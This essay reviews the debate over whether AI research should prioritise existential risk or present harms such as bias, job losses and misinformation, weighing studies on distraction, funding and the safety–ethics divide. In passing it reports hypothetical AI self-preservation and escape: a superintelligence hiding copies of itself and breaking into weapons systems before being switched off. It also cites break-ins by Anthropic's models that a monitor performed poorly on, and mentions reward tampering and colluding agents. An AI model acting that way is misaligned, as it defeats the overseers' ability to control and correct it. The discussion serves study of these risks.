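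Another subject is how to pay people whose work trains a model. Hazra and colleagues recommend royalties based on contribution and describe a proposal that uses the Shapley value, a method from game theory. It gives each contributor the average of what they add over every order in which the contributors could join. Suppose a model would earn $60 if a company trained it only on Ann's books, $40 if only on Ben's, and $120 if on both. Ann adds $60 if she joins first and $80 if she joins second, while Ben adds $40 or $60. Their shares are

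Ann: (60 + 80) / 2 = $70

Ben: (40 + 60) / 2 = $50

which add up to the full $120. With millions of authors nobody could try every order, so researchers would need reliable shortcuts.

Hazra and colleagues consider the objection that markets will adapt, as they did after the Industrial Revolution, when new industries replaced many of the old jobs. That history is less reassuring for workers who lose their income before the new jobs appear. Hazra and colleagues also dispute the view that AI safety should cover only catastrophes, arguing that inequality and lost livelihoods could destabilise society and amount to accumulative existential risk. They cite work suggesting that people could lose influence over society once it no longer needs their labour.

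The paper's evidence is uneven. It cites a study which reported that AI mostly helped the best scientists, but MIT has since disowned that study because it had no confidence in the data. The paper also describes a possible link from job losses to catastrophe but does not test it. Despite its title, the paper calls its position balanced and describes existing safety work as pressing. It makes a good case for adding labour economics to AI safety, but it doesn't show that labour economics should come before research on extinction.

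### Will AI spread slowly enough for society to adapt?

Narayanan and Kapoor offer a broader reason to concentrate on wider effects. They call AI a "normal" technology, like electricity and the internet, because they think it may transform society but people can and should stay in control of it. It takes time for laboratories to invent methods, for companies to turn them into products, for people to start using those products, and for organisations to change how they work. Electricity barely showed up in productivity statistics for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

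On this view, society has time to adapt, and the main dangers come from people and organisations using AI for their own ends. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that if AI is normal technology, inequality, job losses, mass surveillance and the decline of the free press matter far more than an AI takeover.

Narayanan and Kapoor call a catastrophe from misaligned AI "speculative", by which they mean that the true risk may turn out to be zero. The asteroid YR4 was a similar case. In early 2025, astronomers gave it about a 2% chance of hitting Earth in 2032, but it was either going to hit or not, and further observations settled the matter. Narayanan and Kapoor contrast this with nuclear war, where more observation is unlikely to settle the probability. But astronomers responded to their uncertainty by studying the asteroid. If research can show whether a risk is real, the fact that the risk is speculative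 is a reason to do that research.

Narayanan and Kapoor favour resilience, which means preparing society to withstand and recover from harm wherever it starts. For example, laboratories that make DNA to order can screen customers' requests to guard against AI-designed diseases. They oppose nonproliferation, or keeping powerful AI in few hands, because it concentrates power and fails as soon as a model leaks. They want more research on how criminals and other attackers use AI, since existing incident databases rely on news reports. They also want more studies by researchers who disagree with one another, and they consider compromise healthy in research funding.

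The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six parts of this argument, including the claims that adoption will be slow and that speculative risks deserve low priority. The group also wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI speeds up AI research and soon produces superintelligence. *AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 post on LessWrong, objects that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first.

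Evidence from 2026 mostly supports the view that AI is changing the economy slowly. *Margins stay flat outside big tech as workers gain leverage* (Linford, 2026) reports that Apollo's chief economist found flat profit margins at 493 large companies outside the seven biggest technology firms. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, published in May, the journalist Derek Thompson also accepted the economic argument, because unemployment was low and even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable were growing. But margins could stay flat even if companies are using AI, because competition can force them to pass the savings on to customers.

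But Thompson rejected the conclusions about safety. In their reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI, and wrote that models anyone can download were only months behind the best ones. They saw this as a reason to invest in resilience quickly, but admitted that governments had done little to build it because doing so requires many agencies to cooperate.

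Even when defenders act, they can cause harm by rushing. In November, Linford (2026) reported in *Patching AI-found flaws becomes the new bottleneck* that bank executives and the US National Security Agency had told Congress that rushed repairs of software flaws found by AI had caused outages. Narayanan and Kapoor had argued that AI tools for finding flaws tend to favour defenders, who can fix their own systems first. The outages show that institutions can struggle to use that advantage safely. They make research on resilience more urgent, but they also weaken the assumption that society will have time to adapt.

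Slow adoption in hospitals and factories also does little to slow the use of AI inside the companies that build it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of a chatbot to using agents that can write whole files. It also warns that AI able to build its own successors might make loss of control more likely. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor argued that such self-improvement would not remove the outside obstacles to AI's power, but they conceded that their thesis was more likely to be wrong if self-improvement happened.

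They later helped test how close it was. For *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), researchers gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* reports that the agents dropped their most ambitious aims within a day and never fundamentally changed their approach. Two projects are too few to show how fast this might change, but they suggest that agents can be excellent engineers without yet being able to run a research programme.

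Narayanan and Kapoor also predicted that AI would not do much better than trained people at forecasting political events or at persuading people to act against their own interests. If either prediction fails, it could count against them. Scott Alexander of the AI Futures Project replied that humans did not evolve to be ideal forecasters, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor answered that teams with good tools already get most of what the available information can offer. The LessWrong post argues that both predictions are failing or soon will. The prediction about persuasion is especially hard to test, because researchers can't ethically talk people into seriously harming themselves.

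Their case on safety rests partly on slow adoption, but they also argue that people can control AI without giving it perfect goals, by limiting its access, monitoring it and building in automatic stops. They expect a system that follows orders too literally to fail in minor jobs before anyone trusts it with important ones. Earlier tests gave no sign of the break-ins by Anthropic's models, which counts against this last point. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan were calling for a broad set of defences that includes alignment, with resilience at its centre. They also announced a nonprofit, STABL, to study what slows AI's effects on society.

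### Would people notice in time?

Richards and colleagues accept that a superintelligent AI might one day exist, but argue that people would have many chances, which they call "checkpoints", to stop it from killing everyone. One species can wipe out another by competing for resources, hunting it or changing its environment. But AI depends on people for electricity, chips and repairs, so destroying humanity would also destroy AI. That would change only if machines ran the whole economy, from mines to chip factories, and people could intervene long before then. An AI system could also kill with weapons of mass destruction, but governments can refuse to give it control of them.

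Swoboda and colleagues reply that a superintelligence would not need permission. By definition it would be far better than people at planning, persuasion and hacking, so it could earn money on financial markets, break into weapons systems and hide copies of itself before anyone tried to switch it off. This reply shows that the checkpoints might fail against a sufficiently capable system, but not that anyone will build one or that intelligence could overcome every physical obstacle, such as a shortage of chips.

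They find the checkpoint before superintelligence more promising. The psychologist Steven Pinker once described it as simply not building a doomsday computer. For that to work, people must recognise that a system is dangerous and agree to stop. But new abilities can appear unexpectedly in AI models, and developers still understand little of how those models work. When the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause in 2023, no leading laboratory joined.

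Some of the essay's factual premises are out of date. In 2023, Richards and colleagues described AI models as easily fooled and sometimes unable to make critical logical inferences. In November 2026, Anthropic's Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how prime numbers are distributed. Anthropic then used Claude to shorten the computer-checked proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000, as Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *AI #196*.

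The proof also weakens arguments that language models can't reason well enough to become dangerous. Two months earlier, Newport (2026) had argued in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* that just making such models larger would not be nearly enough to reach superintelligence. That may still be true, since a computer can check each step of a proof but can't check whether a new research idea is worth pursuing. But it would be a mistake to assume that a particular intellectual task will remain beyond AI.

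The checkpoints argument still holds, because Richards and colleagues had already assumed for the sake of argument that AI would overcome these weaknesses. AI still can't run the power stations and chip factories it depends on without people. But noticing a danger is less certain than the essay suggests, since one of Anthropic's monitoring programs performed poorly on the break-ins.

A checkpoint is useful only if someone is watching for it and knows what to do when it is reached. That requires tests for dangerous capabilities, ways of detecting deception and plans for stopping a system, all of which are existential-risk research. Richards and colleagues want this research to continue, but at a lower priority than work on present harms. But it takes time, so some of it must begin before a checkpoint is reached.

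A related view is that reducing ordinary human failings, such as greed and carelessness, would also prevent most catastrophes. Swoboda and colleagues agree that this would help, but point out that researchers may have to study extreme scenarios to learn which failings matter most.

### Who gains from warnings about extinction?

Critics also distrust the people who warn about existential risk. *The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2025) accuses technology leaders of presenting superintelligence as inevitable and themselves as the only people who can keep it safe. A company that says its product could end the world also advertises the product's power, which may attract investors. Its leaders become the experts whom governments consult, and strict rules may keep smaller rivals out. Hazra and colleagues describe this danger as regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control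 over its regulators.

Swoboda and colleagues reply that executives usually play risks down, as they did in the tobacco and energy industries. Warning of extinction is also a risky way to avoid regulation, since it may frighten politicians into acting. Many of those who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had no AI company to promote, and Geoffrey Hinton left Google so that he could criticise the industry freely. The comparison with tobacco is imperfect, though, because warning of extinction can make AI seem more impressive, while warning of cancer doesn't do the same for cigarettes.

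A conflict of interest should reduce how much a warning changes people's minds. Suppose someone thinks there is a 5% chance that a danger is real, and then a company warns of it. If companies give such warnings 90% of the time when the danger is real and 30% of the time when it isn't, the chance rises to

(0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.3) = 14%

If companies would give the warning 90% of the time in either case, the warning is not evidence either way, and the chance stays at 5% rather than falling to zero. Samrat X and Sharma (2026) similarly suggest in *The men building AI want us to fear it* that the industry's calls to slow down may be self-serving, but that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic. The philosopher Dan Williams, who is sceptical of the boldest predictions, warns in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026) against treating everyone who expects superintelligence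 as a charlatan, because some of them are pioneers of AI or have strong forecasting records.

Some people who argue for putting the wider effects first also have financial interests. Nick Clegg was a senior executive at Meta when he said that AI's current problems deserved full attention, and Meta would have faced extra costs under strict rules for advanced models. Blaise Agüera y Arcas, who co-wrote the Noema essay, is a vice president at Google. Financial interests don't make their arguments or Anthropic's warnings wrong.

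The charge is more convincing as a criticism of which solutions get funded. Alignment training helps make chatbots commercially useful, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, so companies have a reason to support it whether or not it prevents a catastrophe. They have less reason to pay for research that might show a model should not be sold, or that a competitor or public body should control it. Donors whose wealth depends on AI shares may have the same bias. People who distrust the companies therefore have good reason to want research on existential risk that is funded by someone with no stake in the answer.

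## Does attention to existential risk draw attention from present harms?

The distraction argument is that attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from harms AI causes now. People who want more research on AI's wider effects need not object to research on extinction, but they have a reason to if the argument is right. Because the argument is about cause and effect, evidence could in principle settle it.

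### The argument and its premises

Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *AI and the falling sky*, make the argument in the Journal of Medical Ethics. In outline, it goes like this:

1. The public, journalists, politicians and funders can pay attention to only so much.
2. Extinction makes good headlines, so it gets more attention than the evidence justifies.
3. Some of that attention would otherwise have gone to harms AI causes now.

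Conclusion: warnings about extinction leave present harms with less attention than they would otherwise get.

The present harms that Jecker and colleagues list include biased algorithms, false information, threats to privacy and the displacement of human artists. They also think that talk of human extinction from AI draws attention from AI's benefits and from other threats to humanity, such as nuclear weapons. In the University of Washington press release *Sky-is-falling scenarios distract from risks AI poses today*, Jecker adds that most people in the technology industry don't need to worry about a sexist algorithm refusing them a loan. Jecker and colleagues still recommend that researchers take existential risk seriously alongside other concerns, an approach they call a "wide-angle lens".

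Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct an argument made in newspapers and blogs that talk of existential risk distracts from present harms. The argument has two premises. The first is that such talk increases hype and investment, lets technology executives dominate policy debates, helps companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to write laws for AI that doesn't exist yet. The second is that anything with these effects distracts from present harms.

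They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT probably caused both the investment and the fear of existential risk. Companies still have to deal with present harms. In 2024, Google took an image generator offline because it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor signed laws on deepfakes and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk. Even if all four effects were real, more investment in AI could pay for work on both kinds of harm.

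Swoboda and colleagues concede that some distraction is possible. A regulator worried about bias might require companies to clean up their training data, a step that someone worried about an AI takeover might consider useless. Co-author Risto Uuk works at the Future of Life Institute, which called in 2023 for a pause in training the most powerful AI systems, so the paper doesn't come from a neutral party.

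Their version is easier to refute than the one in the medical journal, because its four effects mostly concern companies' power. The third premise in the outline above matters more. To test it, researchers need to know what people would have paid attention to if nobody had warned of extinction, and the answer could differ for public concern, news coverage, policy and research money.

### Public concern

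The best evidence is about public concern. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, describe three online experiments with 10,800 people. The first, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group read five headlines, each with a short opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about immediate risks, a third read about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten the headlines from real ones in the style of the New York Times, so that differences in writing style would not affect the answers.

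Hoes and Gilardi measured 19 outcomes across the experiments, including support for a petition and for rules on AI. They used three of these outcomes to test the distraction argument: whether people thought AI was capable of causing a harm, how likely they thought the harm was within ten years, and how great they thought its impact would be. They registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, three or four would come out significant at the usual 5% level (P < 0.05) by chance alone, so they also calculated P-values adjusted for the number of tests.

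| Rating | Experiment | Scale | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Adjusted P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | 0.00 |
| | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
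| | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

Reading about extinction made people more worried about it and, if anything, slightly more inclined to think AI could cause immediate harm. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones and that AI was more capable of causing them, but they rated the impact of the two about equally.

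One result does fit the distraction argument. In the second experiment, people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the adjustment. The third experiment didn't reproduce this drop. Its figures imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4, so any true drop in that sample was probably small.

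The experiments have limits, though. Participants read five headlines in one sitting, which is very different from following the news for months. They could also rate every harm as highly as they liked, whereas a foundation can't give the same dollar to two projects. And they were members of an online survey panel, not people who award grants, hire researchers or write laws.

*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of how people come to see AI as human-like, concludes that experiments suggest attention to existential risk doesn't distract individuals from present harms, but leave open how it affects funding, expertise and regulation. Public opinion may not have much influence on those decisions. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025), which is about how to mobilise the public on AI risk, cites research showing that elites and institutions mostly determine policy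 when an issue isn't prominent with the public.

### News coverage

Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, studied 16,312 English-language news articles from 27 countries that reported negative effects of AI. The articles appeared between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the burst of warnings about extinction in spring 2023. About half (50.6%) covered harms to society, such as job losses and political deception, and 32.9% covered legal harms and violations of rights, such as discrimination. Only 7.2% covered existential risks, even though the category included war and loss of control as well as extinction.

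Stories about existential risk clearly did not dominate the news. But an average over almost three years can't show whether they displaced other stories for a few weeks. A front-page warning from a famous scientist also counts the same as a short item on an inside page. A language model sorted the articles, and the researchers couldn't collect most of the articles they had found because of paywalls and missing pages. A better test would compare the number of articles about bias or privacy before, during and after the warnings of 2023.

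### An early check on policy, interest and funding

Swoboda and colleagues rely heavily on an analysis by Grunewald, who looked in late 2023 for signs that present harms had lost attention as existential risk gained it. Grunewald works in AI governance and is closer to the existential-risk side, but looked for evidence when most people were only asserting an answer.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 covered bias, fraud, privacy and job losses as well as catastrophic risks, and members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes and workers' rights. The British government's AI Safety Summit that November fits the distraction argument better, since three of its four discussions of risk were on subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that other international processes were already dealing with bias and misinformation.

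Grunewald also used Google searches to estimate how interest in existential risk affected interest in 14 related topics, people and organisations. Interest in two of them rose with it, including the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Interest in two others, copyright and AI ethics, fell. The other ten showed no clear effect. Grunewald assumes that no outside event affects both kinds of search except through general interest in AI, but admits this is unrealistic. On Twitter, well-known critics of present harms gained followers faster during and after the warnings.

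Funding for present harms didn't collapse either. The Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years in August 2023, compared with $570,000 over five years in 2021. But foundations can take months to approve a grant, so some of these decisions may have come before the warnings. The Ford Foundation was also unlikely to show crowding out, since it was a major funder of AI ethics. A donor that funds both kinds of work would be a harder test.

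Grunewald considered each piece of evidence weak and thought the debate about distraction overlooked the underlying disagreement about how likely extinction is. Nobody would call the risk a distraction if everyone agreed that it was high, or want to spend money on it if everyone agreed that it was negligible.

### What lawmakers did next

Warnings about existential risk reached people in power. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026), in *AI going rogue*, note that the president of the European Commission repeated the warning about extinction in a speech to the European Parliament, and that Yoshua Bengio later chaired one of the Commission's working groups. But in Britain, a House of Lords committee said that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*.

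American states have since passed far more laws on present harms than on catastrophic ones. MultiState's *How Deepfake Regulation Dominated State AI Policy in 2025* counts 144 state AI laws in 2025, up from 99 in 2024. Deepfakes were restricted by 67 of them. Brennen (2026), in *Where State AI Legislation Stands Half Way Into 2026*, counts over 100 more by 1 July 2026. Only California, New York and, since 2026, Illinois have laws aimed at catastrophic risks from the most advanced models. Engine's *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026) reports close to 100 bills on chatbots in 34 states, and at least a dozen of the bills became law.

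These figures show that lawmaking on present harms did not collapse, but states might have passed more such laws, or stricter ones, if nobody had discussed extinction risk. A deepfake ban is also easier to pass than a law that makes employers prove their hiring software is fair, so counting laws could hide a loss of interest in the harder problems.

*Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (2026) describes a dataset of more than 1,000 AI laws and other policy documents, scored from 1 to 3 on how fully they cover each of 24 risks. Researchers could sort the documents by date to see whether coverage of discrimination fell as coverage of dangerous capabilities rose.

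### When should crowding out happen?

Research on existential risk is most likely to displace research on present harms when one organisation pays for both from a fixed budget. If a public agency has $100 million for research on AI's risks and moves $20 million of it to existential risk, research on present harms loses $20 million. The same applies to a parliamentary committee with ten days for hearings or a university department with one vacant post.

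When the money is new, funding for research on existential risk can grow without reducing funding for research on present harms. Suppose donors give an extra $100 million to research on existential risk, of which $70 million comes from newly rich people who had given little before, $25 million from grants for global health and $5 million from grants for AI ethics. Suppose too that other foundations, worried by the publicity, give $8 million more to research on present harms. That research then gains $3 million overall (8 − 5), while global health loses $25 million.

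Concern about existential risk from AI may be drawing money away from other causes. Manifund expects the main AI safety donors to more than triple their giving in 2026, and some of them also support global health or animal welfare. Jecker and colleagues quote the philosopher Amia Srinivasan's ironic question, "why invest in anti-malarial nets when there's a robot apocalypse to halt?" They also note that William MacAskill, a leading defender of giving priority to the long-term future, accepts that this can mean directing resources away from the global poor. The argument that existential risk distracts from present harms may therefore be more convincing for global health problems such as malaria than for harms from AI such as biased algorithms.

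Funding for existential risk can draw researchers away from present harms even if no donor cuts a grant for work on those harms. Machine learning researchers take years to train, and someone who can study deception in a language model could often study bias in it too. If safety organisations raise salaries, they may hire researchers who would otherwise have worked on fairness.

Attention to one danger can also help people who worry about another. Arvind Narayanan has publicly admitted that he was wrong about the distraction argument. He pointed out that since Biden's order, AI safety and AI ethics campaigners had often benefited from each other's efforts, even though they were generally unwilling to work together. The philosopher Huw Price accepts that time and money are finite, but in *Big bang, low bar* (2024) he sees this as a reason to plan for short-term and long-term risks together,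 since regulators have to deal with both.

### How to test it for research

The paper counts described earlier are only a partial test. At the six conferences that Stanford HAI covers, the number of papers on fairness, transparency and privacy grew between 2019 and 2025, while AI safety was also growing quickly. Their share of all papers might have fallen, but that wouldn't prove that AI safety drew attention away from them. When one subject's share rises, the combined share of the others must fall, even if every subject is gaining researchers.

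Grant histories would be better evidence, especially those of donors that fund both kinds of work. If a donor's grants for existential risk rise by $10 million while its total stays the same, other causes must have received $10 million less, and the records would show which ones. But funding is a poor guide to what researchers work on. *A Genealogy of AI Safety* finds that interpretability received about 37 times as much scientific attention as its roughly $1 million in grants would predict.

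Rejected grant applications would be even more useful for measuring whether safety funding draws researchers away from present harms. Suppose a safety fund ranks 200 applicants and pays the top 50. The people ranked 41st to 50th are probably much like those ranked 51st to 60th. If three of the ten who narrowly missed out are studying bias two years later, and none of the ten who narrowly succeeded are, the fund probably drew about three people away from research on bias. Groups of ten are too small to be sure, so researchers would need results from many funding rounds.

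Publication records can show whether individual researchers change subject. A study could compare the share of people who published on fairness in 2021 and had moved to AI safety by 2025 with the rate at which people left fairness research in earlier years. ChatGPT complicates the comparison because it drew people from many fields into work on language models. Some researchers may also have adopted the vocabulary of AI safety to win grants while studying the same problems as before, so someone would have to read the papers, not just search them for keywords. This method would also miss students who went straight into safety but would otherwise have chosen fairness.

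Hiring records would help show whether attention to existential risk draws attention from present harms. Job advertisements show when a university or company creates a post on alignment, and staff lists show whether it left a post on ethics empty at about the same time. Researchers could then compare employers that received new money for AI safety with similar ones that didn't. If both groups kept hiring people to study present harms at the same rate, the new money probably didn't crowd out that work.

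## How separate are the two kinds of research, and can one study serve both?

Competition for researchers and money matters less if one study can serve both aims. Two large studies of publications suggest that AI safety and AI ethics researchers mostly work separately, even where their subjects overlap. These studies describe only part of the divide between existential risk and wider effects, because they leave out most economics and law, and much of the safety research they cover has little to do with extinction.

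### Who works with whom?

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers from twelve conferences, dated 2020 to 2025. The keyword search and language-model check described earlier left 6,442. Of these, 2,874 contained only safety keywords, 2,959 only ethics keywords, and 609 (9.5%) both.

The nearly equal totals for safety and ethics papers are a poor guide to the balance between them. In a test on hand-labelled papers, the keywords found 91% of the safety papers but only 80% of the ethics papers. The collection also lacks the 2025 papers from ICML and NeurIPS, two of the largest conferences. The totals also cover six years in which safety went from far behind ethics to slightly ahead. Silva counted 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers in 2020, but 1,282 and 1,213 in 2025.

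Homophily is people's tendency to associate with others like themselves. Here it means the share of co-author links that join two people in the same field, which Roytburg and Miller put at 83.1%. Of the links involving a safety researcher, 73.5% were with another safety researcher, and the figure for ethics was 68.2%. Both are lower than the overall figure because a link between the fields counts only once in the total but lowers the percentage for each field. For every 73.5 links within safety, there were 26.5 between the fields and about 56.8 within ethics, so the overall share is

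(73.5 + 56.8) / (73.5 + 56.8 + 26.5) = 83.1%

If people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, about half of the links would have stayed within a field.

The division is real, but the 83.1% figure exaggerates it. Co-authors share a paper and therefore its label, so almost any way of splitting researchers by subject would produce high homophily. Roytburg and Miller don't compare their result with other splits, such as the one between computer vision and language processing. They also dropped the 78% of authors who had only one paper in the collection, because the links among them were too sparse to analyse. Of the 4,564 who remained, 51% had keywords from both fields in their papers. The three percentages fit together exactly if there were only two groups, so the calculation apparently assigned each of these mixed authors to one side.

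The labels are also imprecise. "Explainability" and "interpretability" are both on the safety list, so a paper on how to explain a loan refusal to the applicant could count partly or wholly as safety research.

According to the abstract of Roytburg and Miller's paper, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between the fields, but the detailed results are about authors. They traced the shortest chains of co-authors between safety and ethics researchers, and found that the best-connected 5% of authors accounted for 88.1% of these chains. When they shuffled the safety and ethics labels at random, the figure was still 86.4%. The whole network depends on a few people with many co-authors, and their importance has little to do with the divide between safety and ethics.

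Only 16.9% of safety–ethics pairs were within five steps of each other in the network, compared with the 21.5% expected if labels were random. The figure was 23.6% for pairs of safety researchers but only 15.0% for pairs of ethics researchers, so an ethics researcher was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a given safety researcher than of another ethics researcher. Ethics researchers therefore seem to be weakly connected to each other as well as to safety researchers.

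The two groups also publish in different places, but the separation is one-sided. Silva found that only 63 of more than 2,000 safety papers appeared at three conferences that specialise in ethics. About two-thirds of the ethics papers appeared at the mainstream conferences where safety researchers publish.

### Different risks, overlapping problems

According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), AI safety and AI ethics research both took shape in the mid-2010s, but safety researchers started from the problem of alignment and ethics researchers from harms that AI systems were already causing. Critics complained that safety researchers ignored society, and safety research has since broadened to include subjects such as governance.

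Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the topics of 1,770 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers. The totals are almost equal because of where the researchers looked for papers, so the totals don't measure the balance between the fields.

Researchers have found that some risks are studied almost exclusively in either AI ethics or AI safety. Only ethics researchers paid much attention to software that manages workers, the unequal effects of environmental damage, the collection of data without consent, and people's inability to appeal against automated decisions. Safety researchers were almost alone in studying AI systems that improve themselves, agents that secretly cooperate, tampering with the rewards used in training, and models whose written reasoning doesn't match how they reached an answer.

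To find common ground, one of the two researchers also labelled every paper with categories drawn from both fields. Seven concerns stood out as shared, but the two fields tend to approach them differently:

| Shared concern | What ethics researchers tend to study | What safety researchers tend to study |
|---|---|---|
| Models nobody can explain | Whether people can understand and challenge automated decisions | What happens inside a model, so that engineers can monitor and control it |
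| Badly specified systems | Misunderstandings between people and AI, and biases that emerge in use | Requirements and abilities that developers describe wrongly |
| Unreliable tests | Whether tests measure fairness properly | Whether tests measure reliability and dangerous abilities properly |
| Weak governance | Who is liable when a system does harm | How to keep a system reliable throughout its life |
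| Opaque data | Where the data came from, and whether it includes copyrighted or abusive material | What a model memorises and how well it generalises |
| Changing conditions | Whether a system stays fair | Whether a system keeps working |
| Malicious use | Impersonation with deepfakes, and unethical orders to AI systems | Ways around a model's safeguards, cyberattacks and weapons |

A shared concern doesn't guarantee that one study will help both fields. For example, an applicant who wants to appeal a refused loan needs a short explanation and something to act on, while an engineer looking for signs of deception needs a detailed account of the model's internal workings, which would be useless to the applicant. The fields also differ in their methods, as ethics researchers often involve the people a system affects in its design and safety researchers almost never do.

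The language of the two fields is becoming more alike. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a program that turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then measured how close the lists were. The two sets grew more similar over the years, mainly because the safety papers moved towards the ethics papers. That may reflect converging interests. But researchers in both fields have turned to language models, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh warn that AI writing tools may be making everyone's prose more uniform. The sources of the safety papers also changed. Some papers came from a review that stopped in November 2023, and after that papers came only from the websites of laboratories and researchers.

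### How social harms could become existential

Most stories of existential risk from AI involve a decisive event, such as a superintelligent system seizing power. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, Kasirzadeh (2024) describes another kind, accumulative existential risk, in which many smaller disruptions weaken society until a further shock causes an irreversible collapse.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the idea with a scenario set in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of pre-2025 jobs, and the richest 0.1% control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have destroyed trust in the news, governments watch everyone, and criminals can break into household devices. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off electricity across three continents. Markets crash, riots spread, people no longer believe official information, and regional conflicts grow into wars. A healthier society might have restored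 the power and recovered, but in this one each problem makes the others harder to solve.

Past civilisations have collapsed without ending humanity's prospects. Kasirzadeh replies that today's world is far more interconnected, as COVID-19 showed when it disrupted economies everywhere. But the same connections let countries share vaccines and food, and the world recovered from that pandemic. The scenario is weakest where it goes from worldwide chaos to permanent collapse. Kasirzadeh sees no inherent reason to consider accumulative risk less plausible than decisive risk, but leaves simulations that might test it to future research.

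*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a route that doesn't require a collapse. It argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need human workers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less reason to serve people, even if every AI system does exactly what its owner wants. In the milder version, people stay comfortable but no longer decide much. In the extreme version, AI-run businesses outbid people for land and energy until people can't afford basic necessities.

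AI that already exists could also make other existential risks worse. In *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor*, Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen (2022) borrow Ord's term "risk factor" for something that makes an existential catastrophe more likely, or weakens humanity's response to one, without necessarily being a catastrophe itself. A war between great powers is a risk factor, for example, because it might lead to the use of biological weapons. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen argue that social media algorithms could spread false claims about vaccines during a deadly pandemic, and that an AI arms race could raise the chance of nuclear war.

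Suppose the chance that a pandemic permanently destroys civilisation is 1% without online misinformation and 1.1% with it. Research that removed the effect of misinformation would then reduce existential risk by 0.1 percentage points, a large reduction for a project on social media. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen do not estimate such effects, however, and they deliberately say little about AI's benefits. If AI also helps scientists develop vaccines faster, it could reduce the risk from pandemics overall.

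Few academic papers seem to focus on AI's threats to whole societies or economies. Uuk, Gutierrez and colleagues (2024) searched for such research for *A Taxonomy of Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* and kept 86 of 1,781 documents. They sorted the risks into 13 categories, including discrimination, economic disruption and loss of control, and concluded that these risks tend to build up gradually. They recorded what the papers claimed without judging whether it was plausible.

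### From lost jobs to lost control

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) describes three stages by which mass unemployment might lead to a permanent loss of human control: AI systems become generally capable, they displace human labour, and people lose their autonomy. The hardest part to explain is how the second stage leads to the third. Kulveit and colleagues propose the missing steps, but the evidence is weaker for the later ones.

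AI would have to replace most human work, not just change it. Workers have received about 60% of American GDP for over a century, despite repeated automation. Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI could break this pattern because it may also be able to do any new jobs that appear. Labour-market evidence so far is mixed and shows nothing on that scale. But wages might not fall early enough to give much warning. Kulveit and colleagues present a simple model in which wages rise at first and then collapse before AI has taken over every task.

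Governments would then collect more of their revenue from AI companies and less from workers. This needs little evidence, because it follows if most income goes to the owners of AI systems and governments manage to tax it.

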